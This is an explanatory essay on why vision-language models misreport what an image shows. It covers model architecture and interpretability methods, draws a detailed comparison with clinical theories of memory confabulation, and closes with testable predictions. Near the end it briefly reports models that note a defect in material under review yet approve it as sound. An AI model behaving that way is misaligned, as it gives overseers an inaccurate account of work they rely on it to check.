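# Accurate Perception and Confabulated Interpretation in Multimodal AI Models

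## How a model gets from an image to a sentence, and where it can go wrong

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and produces text. People use such models to describe photographs, read documents and answer questions about pictures. Sometimes the picture plainly contradicts the model's answer. Researchers use the word hallucination for output that the input does not support, whatever the cause. In some of these cases, an outside method can still read the correct content from the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its answer. Here, confabulation refers only to this narrower group. Clinicians use the word for a false account that a patient gives without intent to deceive.

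*Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a picture of a red traffic light and a model that answers "green" when asked its colour. The example is invented, but the question has the same form as those in the paper's experiments, which tested two open models on about 6,000 photographs. The prompt contains a question about the traffic light's colour, a list of eleven colours in random order, and an instruction to output exactly one of them.

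Two different faults could produce that "green". The model may never have encoded that the light is red, which Veikherman and colleagues call a visual-representation failure. Or it may have encoded the colour but failed to use it when producing the answer, which they call a visual-utilization failure. Nobody can tell from the answer alone which one occurred. The first calls for a better vision component, while the second calls for better use of what the model has already encoded.

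### From pixels to visual tokens

Most current VLMs consist of a vision encoder, a connector and a language model. The encoder divides the image into small square patches and turns each one into a vector, a list of numbers. It passes information between all the patches, in both directions, as *Reading Images Like Texts* (2025) describes, so the vector for a patch of glowing glass can also reflect the pole underneath it and the street around it. The connector, often a very small neural network, then converts the encoder's output into vectors of the size the language model accepts. In the basic design, these vectors, called visual tokens, are the only information about the image that the language model receives.

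According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), the encoder in Gemma 3, an open model from Google, divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, which makes a grid of 64 by 64, or 4,096 patch vectors. Averaging over neighbouring patches compresses the grid to 16 by 16, so the language model gets 256 visual tokens, each covering a square of 56 by 56 pixels. A distant traffic light 40 pixels tall can end up in a single token together with the sky behind it. If the light's colour is lost at this point, later stages can't recover it, and the failure is one of representation.

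Other models make this trade-off differently. Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a connector that merges each two-by-two block of encoder features into one visual token. Qwen3-VL also adds features from three depths of the encoder to the language model's first three layers, which gives finer visual detail a second path into the model. *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026) examines nine models that add visual features at several layers in this way. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), the larger Gemma 4 models offer five limits on visual tokens per image, ranging from 70 to 1,120.

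The encoder usually comes with weights from earlier training, while the connector starts from scratch, as the *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) explains. The same report notes that developers leave the visual tokens out of the training objective, so the model has to predict only the text. Training therefore puts no direct pressure on the language model to keep a faithful record of the picture, except where predicting the right words depends on one.

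### From visual tokens to a word

The language model lines up visual tokens and text tokens in one sequence and passes them through a stack of layers, often several dozen. At each layer every position in the sequence holds a vector, its hidden state. Attention is the step in which one position collects information from others. Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024), in *What's in the Image?*, write it in the standard form:

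$$A=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}+M\right),\qquad M[p,q]=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } q\le p\\ -\infty & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Q represents the information relevant to each position, K represents the information available there, and d is the length of their vectors. The product of Q and K gives a score for every pair of positions, and the softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to one. The causal mask M sets the scores for later positions to minus infinity, which gives them a weight of zero, so position p can collect information only from itself and earlier positions.

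In the usual layout the image comes before the question, so the visual tokens cannot depend on the question. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) checked this on two open models in *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*. They swapped the question and compared the hidden states of the visual tokens, and the largest difference at any layer was exactly 0.0. When they put the question first, some values in the deep layers changed by as much as 155.7.

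Placing the image before the question is a strong convention. Most model cards recommend it, according to Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Twice, Look Twice*. Anthropic gives the same advice for its Claude models, as does Google for Gemini prompts that contain a single image. Abhinandan and colleagues found that putting the question first lowered accuracy in four of the five models they tested, even though a model that already has the question could encode the image with it in mind. The question did shift the visual tokens toward the concepts it mentioned. On NaturalBench, a benchmark that scores questions in groups and gives no credit for a group with any error, Qwen3-VL-8B got 27.0% of groups right with the question first and 35.1% with the image first.

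In the usual order, the model encodes the whole street scene before anything in the sequence marks the traffic light as important. If the visual tokens encode "red", they also encode the parked cars and shop signs, and later positions have to pick out the light's color.

How visual information reaches the answer is partly known. Kaduri and colleagues asked a large open model, InternVL2-76B, to describe 80 photographs, then cut attention links between groups of tokens. They scored each new description by how well its objects matched those in the original, with 1 for a perfect match. Cutting the answer's direct link to the visual tokens still left a score of 0.4, because the prompt tokens had already absorbed a summary of the image. Cutting the prompt tokens' link to the image reduced the score to zero, even though the answer kept its direct link. Most of the transfer took place in the middle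 layers. Abhinandan and colleagues report compatible results for yes/no questions on Qwen3-VL-8B. With the image placed first, cutting the direct link from the answer position to the image did not change accuracy, while cutting the answer position's link to the question lowered it by 5.6 points. For short answers, then, much of the visual evidence seems to reach the answer through the question tokens. This makes a utilization failure possible, because the question tokens may gather the colour of the wrong object, or gather too little, even when the earlier visual tokens contain the right colour.

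In the last step, the model projects its final hidden state onto its vocabulary and applies a softmax, which gives each possible next token a probability (*Vision Function Layer in Multimodal LLMs*, 2025). It then either takes the most probable token (greedy decoding) or draws one at random according to the probabilities (*From Pixels to Prompts*, 2026). Suppose the correct word is "red", but the model gives "green" a probability of 0.45 and "red" 0.35. Greedy decoding prints "green", and the text doesn't show that "red" was a close second. If the two probabilities were swapped, greedy decoding would always print "red", but random drawing would still print "green" about a third of the time. Veikherman and colleagues used greedy decoding, which removes that source of error from their results.

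The chosen token joins the sequence and the model computes the next one. Everything it writes from then on has "green" in its context.

### Designs that differ

Cross-attention, the older alternative, keeps the image out of the sequence. Extra layers let the text positions collect information from the image vectors and add it to what they have gathered from the text. Flamingo, an early large VLM, made this design popular. *CASA* (Böhle, Royer and colleagues, 2025) recounts that direct insertion of visual tokens has since become dominant, but reports that cross-attention came within a few per cent of it on most benchmarks under identical training. In plain cross-attention, the image vectors stay the same from layer to layer and the question cannot alter them, so a researcher who wants to follow the image through the layers has to look at the text positions.

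Some newer models have no separate encoder. Gemma 4 12B uses a single matrix multiplication to feed patches of 48 by 48 pixels into the language model. Ogata and Nakashima (2026), in *Virtual Encoders in Multimodal Transformers*, tested how early in a model a simple classifier could tell which of 31 concepts an image showed, where guessing would be right about 3% of the time. In Gemma 4 12B, the classifier was right 8.4% of the time at the input and 95.5% by layer 21. In Qwen3-VL, which has an encoder, it was right 94.2% of the time at the input. They then added heavy noise to Gemma 4 12B's visual tokens at one layer at a time and asked the model whether the thing pictured was alive. Noise at any layer up to about the 23rd lowered the model's score to what it would get by always giving the more common answer. Noise at later layers did not lower the score, which suggests that other positions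 already held the information needed to answer.

A detail that was "never encoded" may therefore have been lost at different stages in different models. In an encoder-free model, the first half of the language model does much of the visual processing, so failing to find a detail in an early layer is weak evidence that the model never encoded it. Developers are also moving toward training on images and text together from the start. *Can Discrete Tokens Serve as Semantically Lossless Representations of Visual Signals?* (2026) gives Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3 as examples. Most studies of VLM internals use models with the conventional three-part design, and their layer numbers do not carry over to these newer models.

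### Encoding, answer and framing

When a model answers a question about an image, its encoding, answer and framing may not match. The encoding is the information about the image in the model's activations. The answer is the claim that responds to the question, here "green". The framing is what the output adds around the answer, including the reasons given, the confidence expressed, and any claim that the model looked at the image.

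A model can frame the same wrong answer in different ways. It might write only "Green". It might write that the light looks green but that glare makes it hard to be certain. Or it might write that the bottom lamp is lit and the car may proceed, which adds an invented detail to support the error. The prompt that Veikherman and colleagues used allows only the first kind of response, so their experiments cover encoding and answer but not framing. A framing can also be false when the answer is right, as when a model names the correct colour but justifies it with a reflection that is not in the picture.

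Perception is accurate, as the term is used here, when an outside method can decode evidence for the true answer from the model's hidden states. The term describes how the model encodes the image and does not imply that the model experiences anything. Accuracy also depends on the question, since a model may encode the colour of the light but lose the lettering on the sign beside it. Accurate perception is easier to establish than to rule out, because a method that finds no evidence may have been too weak to detect it.

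### Reading and changing activations

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a model's hidden states while the model stays fixed. For the traffic light, the researcher would collect the hidden states h for many pictures of red and green lights and fit weights w and a constant b so that w·h + b is positive for red and negative for green. If the rule also works on new pictures, the colour is decodable. However, a probe may rely on some other difference between the two groups. Zhang and colleagues trained a probe to separate harmless from harmful requests about the same photographs. With a blank grey image in place of every photograph, it scored 0.9645 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, because the wording of the requests revealed which were harmful.

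The logit lens needs no training. It applies the model's own output layer, normally used only on the final hidden state, to a hidden state from an intermediate layer, and shows which words that state makes most likely. Veikherman and colleagues did this for visual tokens from the part of a photograph that showed a plate. The top words were uninformative in the early layers, but from the middle layers on they were "plate", "white" and "round". For the red light, one would check whether "red" ranked above the other ten colours.

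Both instruments are separate from the model, so they can decode a pattern that no later layer uses.

Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in its hidden states. The researcher runs the model on two inputs, copies hidden states from one run into the other, and checks whether the answer changes. In the traffic light example, the researcher would copy the visual tokens from a picture of a green light into the run on the red one. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment with coloured squares in which the model had to name the colour of the square on one side of another. Swapping the visual tokens in the left and right strips of the image with those from a second image made the model name the wrong square's colour. Swapping only the tokens on the squares did not reliably have this effect. Information about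 the order of the squares was partly in the background tokens, where a probe aimed at the objects would have missed it.

Steering changes activations in a chosen direction rather than copying them from another run. In the simplest form, the researcher subtracts the average hidden state for green lights from the average for red lights, adds a multiple of the difference to the hidden states as the model runs, and checks whether "red" becomes more likely. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) applies steering inside the vision encoders of Gemma 3 and InternVL3 and has each VLM explain the features of its own encoder. (Abhinandan and colleagues use "steering" to mean the prompt's effect on the visual tokens.) A related intervention increases the attention from the text to one part of the image instead of changing the hidden states directly. Veikherman and colleagues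 multiplied the attention weight on the relevant object by about seven, before rescaling, and in one example the model's answer changed from "wood" to the correct "glass". The same setting made nearly 5% of previously correct answers wrong.

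## What clinical theories say about confabulating patients

Clinicians who study memory have long asked whether a patient who gives a false account of his own life has lost the true memory, or still has it and goes wrong while searching for it or checking what comes to mind. A similar question arises when a model misreports a colour, which it may never have encoded or may have encoded but not used. Most theorists now put the patient's fault in retrieval rather than storage, partly because patients also confabulate about things they learned long before their injury. These theorists disagree about which part of retrieval fails.

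In *Confabulation*, Moscovitch describes HW, a 61-year-old patient who had a haemorrhage near the anterior communicating artery, a short vessel that links the arteries of the two frontal lobes. After surgeons clipped the artery, large areas of both frontal lobes lost their blood supply. Scans showed no damage to the temporal lobes, whose inner parts store new memories.

In a 1987 interview, HW said he had been married for about four months. He also said he had four children, gave nearly correct ages for two of his sons (32 and 22), and laughed that this was not bad for four months. When the interviewer pressed him, he explained that he and his wife had adopted the children. His record showed a marriage of more than 30 years. HW agreed that his story was a little strange, but 30 years sounded no more reasonable to him, and he still believed he had been married for four months.

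Moscovitch separates two kinds of error in this exchange. HW's answer of four months is a primary confabulation, an honest reply to a plain question. The adoption story is a secondary confabulation, which he produced to reconcile the four months with having four grown children. The explanations that split-brain patients invent for their own actions look more like this second kind. HW knew enough to reject the four months, since he supplied his sons' ages himself, but he did not use that knowledge to do so.

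Most confabulations are less odd than this. Dalla Barba and La Corte (2015), in *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness*, report that bizarre or fantastic confabulations made up less than 5% of the total in their group's studies. In the most common kind, the patient mistook a habit or repeated event for one particular occasion. One of their patients, waiting for a brain scan, told the radiologist that he had come with a friend who was being treated in the neurology department. The friend did not exist, but the radiologist suspected nothing. A listener usually needs independent knowledge of the patient's life to recognise a confabulation.

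### Provoked and spontaneous confabulation

In 1987 the psychiatrist Michael Kopelman divided confabulations into provoked ones, which a question draws out, and spontaneous ones, which the patient offers without prompting. Many later researchers treated the spontaneous form as simply the more severe one. Schnider, von Daniken and Gutbrod (1996), in *The mechanisms of spontaneous and provoked confabulations*, tested that assumption on 16 patients with severe amnesia. Because an examiner can never be sure that nothing in the situation prompted a remark, they counted a patient as a spontaneous confabulator only if he or she had at some point acted on a confabulation. Six patients had done so. To measure the provoked form, they counted the false words each patient produced when recalling a list.

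Schnider and colleagues concluded that spontaneous confabulation and the production of false words in a memory test were two disorders with different mechanisms, because each occurred without the other. One of the six spontaneous confabulators, a 58-year-old woman, packed her suitcase one morning and told a nurse that she had to go and feed her little boy, though all her children were adults. She produced no false words in the word-list test. A 42-year-old woman produced 37, where healthy people average about one, but she knew where she was, ran her own daily affairs and never acted on a false belief. The spontaneous confabulators as a group also produced no more false words than the remaining patients.

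The two forms are less clearly separate than that conclusion implies. A wrong word in a list is a much narrower error than a false answer about one's own marriage. One patient invented unrealistic plans for the day whenever someone asked her, but she was still classed as non-spontaneous because she never tried to carry them out. In a later Spanish study, 22 of 24 patients with spontaneous confabulations also confabulated when an interviewer questioned them. The two forms can occur separately, but they usually occur together in patients ill enough to enter such studies. Dalla Barba and La Corte add that some confabulations fit neither of Kopelman's categories.

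### Strategic retrieval

Moscovitch's theory starts by distinguishing two ways of remembering. In associative retrieval, a specific cue brings up a memory more or less automatically, as when a photograph of a beach reminds someone of a holiday there. Strategic retrieval is deliberate, and people need it when the cue is too weak. Moscovitch calls it problem-solving applied to memory.

A man who is asked how long he has been married may not recall the number at once. He first frames the problem as finding the length of time from his wedding to today. He then searches, using whatever he knows about his life and the world, and may recall which job he had at the time or that his eldest child was born a year or two later. He is looking for a cue, such as the church or the year, that is specific enough for associative retrieval to take over. The cue brings up an item, such as "1955", and he checks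 whether it answers the question and fits with the ages of his children. If it does not fit, he searches again, and he repeats the cycle until he has an answer or gives up. The order can vary, since a striking cue may bring up the memory before he has reconstructed the setting.

Damage to this process produces two kinds of failure. The patient gives no answer when the cue is weak and he starts no search. He confabulates when a poor search or a stray association brings up a wrong item and he does not check it properly. Moscovitch notes that failing to answer is the more common error. It also happens when the patient could readily answer if he could devise a way to search for the answer, which suggests that the damage affects the search as well as the check.

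Other work on frontal patients is consistent with the part about search. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* (McCormick, Ciaramelli and colleagues, 2018) reviews a study in which researchers recorded sixteen events in people's lives and later interviewed them about those events. Patients with prefrontal damage recalled slightly fewer events than healthy people and used no strategy of their own to put them in order, but they described the events they did recall in as much detail as healthy people. Patients with damage to the medial temporal lobes recalled fewer events, and in much less detail. This contrast would be expected if prefrontal damage spares the memory record but impairs access to it. In another study in the same review, however, patients with damage to the lower middle part of the prefrontal cortex gave thin accounts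 of how a whole event unfolded.

Moscovitch and his colleagues later divided the check in two. The early check is fast and preconscious. It assesses how relevant an association is as it comes up, and the person experiences the result as a feeling of rightness or its absence. The later check is slow, conscious and effortful, and compares the item with other knowledge. In HW's case, the early check would have had to make "four months" feel wrong at once, and the later one would have had to compare that answer with his son's age, 32. People seldom verify a memory that feels entirely right, so a fault in the early check could leave the later one intact but unused.

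### Testing the theory against temporal confusion

Gilboa, Alain and colleagues (2006), in *Mechanisms of spontaneous confabulations*, compared the strategic retrieval theory with its main rival, the theory that patients confuse memories from different times. They ran three experiments with four confabulating patients, eight patients who had had the same type of aneurysm (a ballooning of an artery wall) but did not confabulate, and 16 healthy people. The eight non-confabulating patients had a similar injury and in many cases memory problems too, so a deficit found in both patient groups cannot be sufficient for confabulation.

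Temporal confusion did not distinguish confabulating patients, since patients who did not confabulate also showed it. The confabulating patients differed in what they accepted as true. The evidence comes from recognition tests, in which the experimenter presents an item and the patient judges whether it is correct. In free recall, a wrong answer may come from searching memory badly or from checking the result badly, and an observer can't tell which. A recognition test supplies the item, so the patient has little to search for, and a wrong "yes" suggests that checking failed. The test doesn't fully separate the two, because healthy people sometimes reject a false item by recalling the true one ("it can't have been Rome, we were in Naples that summer"), which a patient who searches poorly can't do.

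The confabulating patients accepted even implausible lures, which are false items that conflict with things the person still knows. This is stronger evidence of a faulty check than accepting plausible lures, which anyone with a weak memory might do, because a working check could reject an implausible lure without any memory of the event. The patients were also as sure of false items as of true ones. If everything feels right to a patient, the feeling can't help them tell true items from false ones, and they have no reason to start the slower check.

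With only four patients, one unusual case makes up a quarter of the group, and a difference between groups must be large to be distinguished from chance. The result on temporal confusion is stronger because it requires only that some patients are confused about time and do not confabulate. Four patients are too few to support the claim that faulty monitoring is the cause of confabulation.

### Temporal confusion and the reality filter

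The rival theory has good evidence of its own. Schnider and colleagues showed their 16 patients a run of 120 pictures. Eight of these came back five times each, and the patient had to say, for every picture, whether it had already appeared in that run. An hour later the patients did a second run with the same pictures, but a different eight came back, and the instruction was to forget the first run altogether. Now every picture was familiar, and familiarity no longer helped. A patient who said "yes" to a picture on its first appearance in the second run was probably remembering it from an hour before. The score was

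$$\text{temporal confusion}=\frac{FP_2}{H_2}-\frac{FP_1}{H_1}$$

where FP is the number of wrong "yes" answers in a run and H the number of correct ones. A patient with 4 wrong and 40 correct in the first run, then 18 wrong and 36 correct in the second, would score 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. Dividing by the correct answers allows for patients who recognise little, or who say "yes" whenever they are unsure.

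All five spontaneous confabulators who took this test scored higher than every other patient and every healthy person. No other measure in the study separated them nearly as well. In the first run, and in two similar tests with nonsense words and designs, they had done about as well as the other amnesic patients, and some performed in the normal range. They had stored the pictures but lacked a sense of which run each one belonged to. Scores on the test were unrelated to the number of false words a patient produced in list recall, which fits the view that the two forms of confabulation differ.

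*Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* (Schnider, 2013) develops this into a theory that the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eye sockets, filters memories by signalling when an activated memory does not refer to the present. These patients' lesions overlap most in the rear inner part of this region. According to the theory, without the signal, any thought that comes up feels as if it were about the present, and the patient acts on it. Recordings of brain activity in healthy people suggest that the brain sorts a memory as current or not before the person recognises what it is. Pictures that were familiar but new to the current run produced a distinct response 200 to 300 milliseconds after they appeared, whereas the responses that go with recognising a picture came at 400 to 600 milliseconds.

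Schnider connects the filter with extinction, the ability to drop an expectation once it stops coming true. A retired psychiatrist on his ward kept leaving therapy sessions to see her patients, never found any, and went on expecting them. In a task where patients had to predict which of two faces would have a target on its nose, those who confused reality learned the rule as well as other amnesic patients but had more trouble dropping it when it changed. Recovery also supports his account, since among eight patients his group followed, scores on the picture test returned to normal only in those who stopped confabulating.

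This is the best single marker of spontaneous confabulation in the literature, but it may not cause the confabulation. The brain recordings come from healthy people, and Schnider calls the part of his model that concerns patients hypothetical. His result is also hard to reconcile with the 2006 experiments, in which patients who did not confabulate also showed temporal confusion. Differences in tasks and patients may explain the disagreement. One of Gilboa and colleagues' tasks used pictures that merely resembled earlier ones. According to Schnider, rejecting such a picture also produces a signal at 200 to 300 milliseconds, but with the opposite electrical sign, so the two tasks do not seem to measure the same ability.

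Moscovitch's main objection to the theory of temporal confusion is that patients also confabulate about history, geography and fairy tales, and confusion over when something happened to them cannot explain a false fairy tale. The strength of this objection depends on how common such errors are. *Confabulations in alcoholic Korsakoff patients*, a study of 42 people whose amnesia followed heavy drinking, found that the patients confabulated more than healthy people overall, but most of all about events in their own lives. A theory of strategic retrieval can accommodate that pattern, because personal events usually need more search than well-learned facts do. A theory of temporal confusion predicts the pattern directly, but the errors about general knowledge then need a separate explanation.

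Dalla Barba and La Corte offer a different theory about time. They argue that patients are still aware of a personal past, present and future, but that this awareness malfunctions, so that they take something they did many times for a single event. A 67-year-old patient of theirs said that her illness had begun with a sore throat that kept her home from school. The theory accounts well for such everyday content, and for why patients confabulate about tomorrow as readily as about yesterday. It has more trouble explaining HW's confabulation about a four-month marriage, because getting married is not a habitual event.

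### Source monitoring and executive control

The psychologist Marcia Johnson and her colleagues explain confabulation as a failure of source monitoring, the ability to tell where a memory came from. One form of source monitoring is reality monitoring, which means telling what happened from what one only imagined. Psychiatric Times' *confabulation bridge between neurology and psychiatry* lists source monitoring as one of the three main recent approaches, along with strategic retrieval and temporal confusion. Some errors look very much like source-monitoring failures. HW once took Moscovitch for an insurance salesman after the two had been talking about a friend of HW's who sold insurance. HW had an accurate, recent memory of a salesman but attached it to the wrong person.

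But poor source memory also occurs in people who do not confabulate, including people without amnesia. Schnider adds that ordinary source tests require conscious effort, engage a different part of the frontal lobes and do not predict who will act on false memories. His patients sometimes recalled events they had only talked about as if they had lived through them, but he attributes this to the failed filter, because a thought that feels current when it comes up is stored in memory as an experience. Source errors would then be a frequent result of the disorder rather than its root cause.

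An older and broader view attributes confabulation to amnesia combined with poor executive control, meaning the planning, inhibition and self-checking that clinicians associate with the frontal lobes. This explains why most amnesic patients don't confabulate. But Schnider and colleagues found no difference between spontaneous confabulators and the other patients on their frontal-lobe tests. Patients who named more words in a fluency test and recalled more of the list after a delay also produced more false words, a form of provoked confabulation. The researchers suggest that these patients search a poor memory widely and so retrieve more words, both correct and false. Moscovitch partly defends the executive view by arguing that the standard tests are sensitive to the outer side of the frontal lobes, while confabulation is associated with damage to the lower middle part, which those tests may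 miss. That is reasonable, but the theory can't be properly tested until someone measures the functions of that lower middle part.

### Gap-filling and "I don't know"

The most familiar explanation is that patients make things up to cover gaps in their memory, perhaps out of embarrassment. The American psychiatric manual of 1994 defined confabulation this way. Schnider and colleagues tested the idea by mixing 15 ordinary questions with 15 about things that do not exist, asking, for example, who Princess Lolita is and where Premont is. Nobody can know the answers to these, so a patient who fills gaps indiscriminately should answer them freely.

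Nine of the 15 patients who took the test, including two spontaneous confabulators, answered none of the fake questions. Healthy people answered 0.8 on average, other amnesic patients 1.1 and spontaneous confabulators 3.2, but the difference was not statistically significant. Patients with more false words in the list test did not answer significantly more fake questions. A patient who confidently describes a meeting that never took place may thus say "I don't know" to a fake question. This fits the idea that confabulation needs some real memory to start from better than the idea that it fills gaps in memory.

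The average of 3.2, however, comes from only five spontaneous confabulators. The published mean, median and range imply that two of them answered seven and eight of the fifteen questions, while the other three answered one or none. With groups this small, the lack of a significant difference does not show that there is no difference. The data do rule out gap-filling as something all confabulators share, but it may still contribute to confabulation in some of them.

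Moscovitch accepts a limited role for gap-filling. HW's story about adoption fills a gap, but his own claim about the four months had created it. Moscovitch also questions the wider idea that patients defend themselves against painful facts, because most confabulating patients with sudden brain injuries are strikingly indifferent to their condition, which is hard to reconcile with a defence against anxiety. However, he reports that among patients with dementia, those who had always tended to deny or rationalise illness, and who had a need for prestige, were two or three times more likely to confabulate. According to the review *Confabulations (II)*, gap-filling models are now outdated, while motivational accounts have been regaining popularity. His objection and the motivational accounts are compatible if motives influence which false memory a patient accepts and brain damage explains why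 the patient accepts one at all.

### What the lesions do not settle

Anatomical evidence has not settled the dispute between the theories so far. Schnider holds that, leaving aside dementia and confusional states, every known patient with spontaneous confabulation and a well-defined lesion had damage to the rear inner orbitofrontal cortex or to regions directly connected with it. Dalla Barba and La Corte include all forms of confabulation and count more than 20 regions in which lesions have accompanied it, so part of the disagreement is about which patients to include.

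Dalla Barba and La Corte disagree more directly with Schnider about the hippocampus, the structure in the temporal lobe on which new memories depend. Dalla Barba and La Corte argue that confabulators always have at least part of the hippocampus working on at least one side, and they cite a review of 79 cases in which none had hippocampal lesions. They say that patients who have lost it on both sides are amnesic and do not confabulate. Schnider replies that confabulating patients often have no hippocampal damage but can have severe damage. If Dalla Barba and La Corte are right, confabulation requires a memory system that still supplies some stored material.

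### A treatment trial

If these patients had lost the ability to check memories, a few weeks of practice should help them little. In *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury*, Triviño, Ródenas and colleagues (2017) tested a treatment on 20 patients who had confabulated for at least three months without improving. Ten received nine sessions over three weeks. The other ten waited three weeks, and five of them then received the treatment too.

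In each session, patients studied twelve items, such as pictures, news stories or photographs from their own lives, and recalled them immediately and again ten minutes later. The therapist then went through every answer, corrected any errors, and showed the original items again so that patients had no reason to doubt the corrections. Patients were also told to think before answering and that giving no answer was better than guessing. The outcome measure was their recall of other material in three sessions without feedback, with 72 opportunities to answer in total.

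| Group | Confabulations | Correct answers | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated, before | 30.0 | 22.0 | 26.3 |
| Treated, after | 8.1 | 42.6 | 22.3 |
| Waiting, before | 29.9 | 20.9 | 29.5 |
| Waiting, after three weeks | 35.5 | 22.0 | 19.2 |

In the treated group, confabulations fell by almost three quarters and correct answers nearly doubled. The number of unanswered questions hardly changed, so the patients did not improve by keeping quiet. In the waiting group, confabulations rose and unanswered questions fell, as if patients were now giving false answers where they had previously given none. The five who then had the treatment dropped to 11.0 confabulations. Before the trial, all ten patients in the treated group had acted on false beliefs, nine of them daily. Afterwards only one still did, occasionally.

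Triviño and colleagues argue that such a quick recovery makes sense only if the slower checks had survived the injury but the patients were not using them. They suggest that several candidate memories normally compete, which makes the person uncertain and prompts a check. In a confabulating patient, one candidate wins too early, so the patient feels no doubt and does not check. The researchers' other test results are consistent with this. General memory remained poor and scores on executive tests did not change significantly, but patients wrongly recognised fewer words they had never studied (7.4 on average, down from 12.5).

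The trial provides stronger evidence that confabulation can be reduced than it does for this explanation. The researchers assigned patients to groups sequentially, and later partly by where they lived, rather than at random. The therapist knew which group each patient was in, and the waiting group received no comparable attention. The researchers also looked at the results after six patients per group and then recruited more. The sessions trained patients to attend carefully while studying as well as to check their answers, so better study may account for much of the rise in correct recall. Confabulated answers in a separate interview fell from 17.4 to 7.4. This result is more relevant to the explanation because the questions concerned the patients' own lives and general knowledge rather than newly studied items. But the waiting group did not repeat that interview before treatment, so there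 is no untreated comparison.

One set of drawings gives evidence about where the false content enters. Before treatment, the 20 patients copied an abstract line figure and then drew it again from memory. Their copies were poor, but none contained anything invented. When drawing from memory, 13 patients added things such as houses or rockets. Triviño and colleagues think that these patients fixed on a detail, such as a triangle, and built the rest around it with complete certainty.

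## What the clinical theories predict for a model

Clinicians have disagreed about which step fails in a confabulating patient, partly because they can study memory only indirectly, mostly through what the patient says and does. A researcher with an open model can also read and change its hidden states, and can ask a new question about the same picture without its earlier answer in the context. The clinical theories therefore make testable predictions about a model that calls a red traffic light green.

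| Step that fails | What a researcher should find | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding | The true content is not decodable | A well-controlled probe decodes it |
| Retrieval | The true content is decodable, and better cues lead to the right answer | The content is not decodable, or better cues make no difference |
| Monitoring | No internal signal marks the error, or one does but the answer ignores it; a yes/no question does not cure the error | A yes/no question cures the error, or the model corrects itself when the signal appears |
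| Reality filtering | Material from training appears in the account as part of the present image | Errors do not lean towards typical content, or the model can tell what is typical from what this image shows |

An encoding failure is easier to rule out than to confirm, since a probe that finds no trace of red may be too weak to detect it. Finding red is good evidence against an encoding failure, provided the probe doesn't also find red when a blank image replaces the photograph.

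Testing for a retrieval failure requires a further experiment, in which the researcher gives the model a better cue. The researcher might ask, "What colour is the lamp above the blue van?" The cue has to help the model find the evidence without adding any. An enlarged crop of the light does not qualify, because the encoder then uses many more patches to represent it, and the right answer may come from detail that was missing the first time.

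*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for facts that text models learn in training. It tested models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club. A fact counted as encoded if the model could usually supply the missing name when given the original passage up to the name. It counted as known only if, without the passage, the model usually answered each of four questions correctly, including two that asked for the fact in reverse. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95 to 98% of the facts, but could not recall 25 to 33% unless they reasoned before answering. Models did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones, but were no worse at picking the reverse answer from a list. This is what a retrieval failure should look like. However, these facts were stored in the models' weights, whereas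 a model has to get the colour of a traffic light from the activations that one picture produces.

The monitoring prediction is based on the finding that confabulating patients accept even implausible false items in recognition tests. If a model's check is broken in the same way, it should also say "yes" when someone asks whether the light is green. If asking the question corrects the error, the check works, but the model may not run it unless asked, which is close to what Triviño and colleagues suspect of their patients. The other possibility is that a warning exists but has no effect. *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint* (2026) describes models that record a defect in the material under review and then approve it as sound. It borrows the term anosodiaphoria, the clinical term for knowing about one's disability but showing no concern.

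In his theory of reality filtering, Schnider suggests that the filter is needed most when the present closely resembles a past situation. If so, a model with a faulty filter should invent a refrigerator more often in an ordinary kitchen that lacks one than in an unusual room. But adding typical objects is weak evidence of a faulty filter by itself, because a model that never encoded the scene would also guess something typical. Healthy people make such errors too. After hearing "hill", "valley" and "range", they often falsely recognise "mountain". McCormick and colleagues report that patients with damage to the lower middle part of the prefrontal cortex do so less often. On this measure, a model that adds typical objects behaves more like a healthy person than a patient.

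### Captions as recall, yes/no questions as recognition

Captioning resembles free recall because the prompt "Describe this image" doesn't specify which objects to mention, whereas "Is there a clock in the image?" names the object, as a recognition test does. A model can give contradictory answers to the two kinds of prompt. *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* (2025) describes a model that included a dining table and a potted plant in its caption of a living room but answered no when asked whether they were there.

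In *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured the gap on 500 photographs. They had LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older open model, caption each photograph, then asked it whether each object it had invented was in the image. If the model answered no, they deleted the object from the caption. The share of captions with at least one invented object fell from 49% to 36%, and invented objects fell from 14.3% to 9.3% of all objects mentioned. These figures imply that the model denied roughly four in ten of the objects it had invented and confirmed the rest.

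The researchers asked only about invented objects, so a model that answered "no" to every question would have scored perfectly. *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) asked LLaVA about all the objects in its captions, and LLaVA denied that about 10% of them were present. A separate estimate also tended to rate those objects as less likely to be present, so the denials were not random. The paper concludes that language priors, rather than misread images, cause some of the inventions.

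The comparison with memory tests is loose. A recognition test usually shows the person the studied item again, while the yes/no question gives the model only a word to compare with the picture. That word may also direct the model to the right part of the image, so a correct "no" could come from better retrieval as easily as from a working check. And by the time the model mentions the clock in a caption, its context includes several sentences it has already written, which are absent when the question is asked separately.

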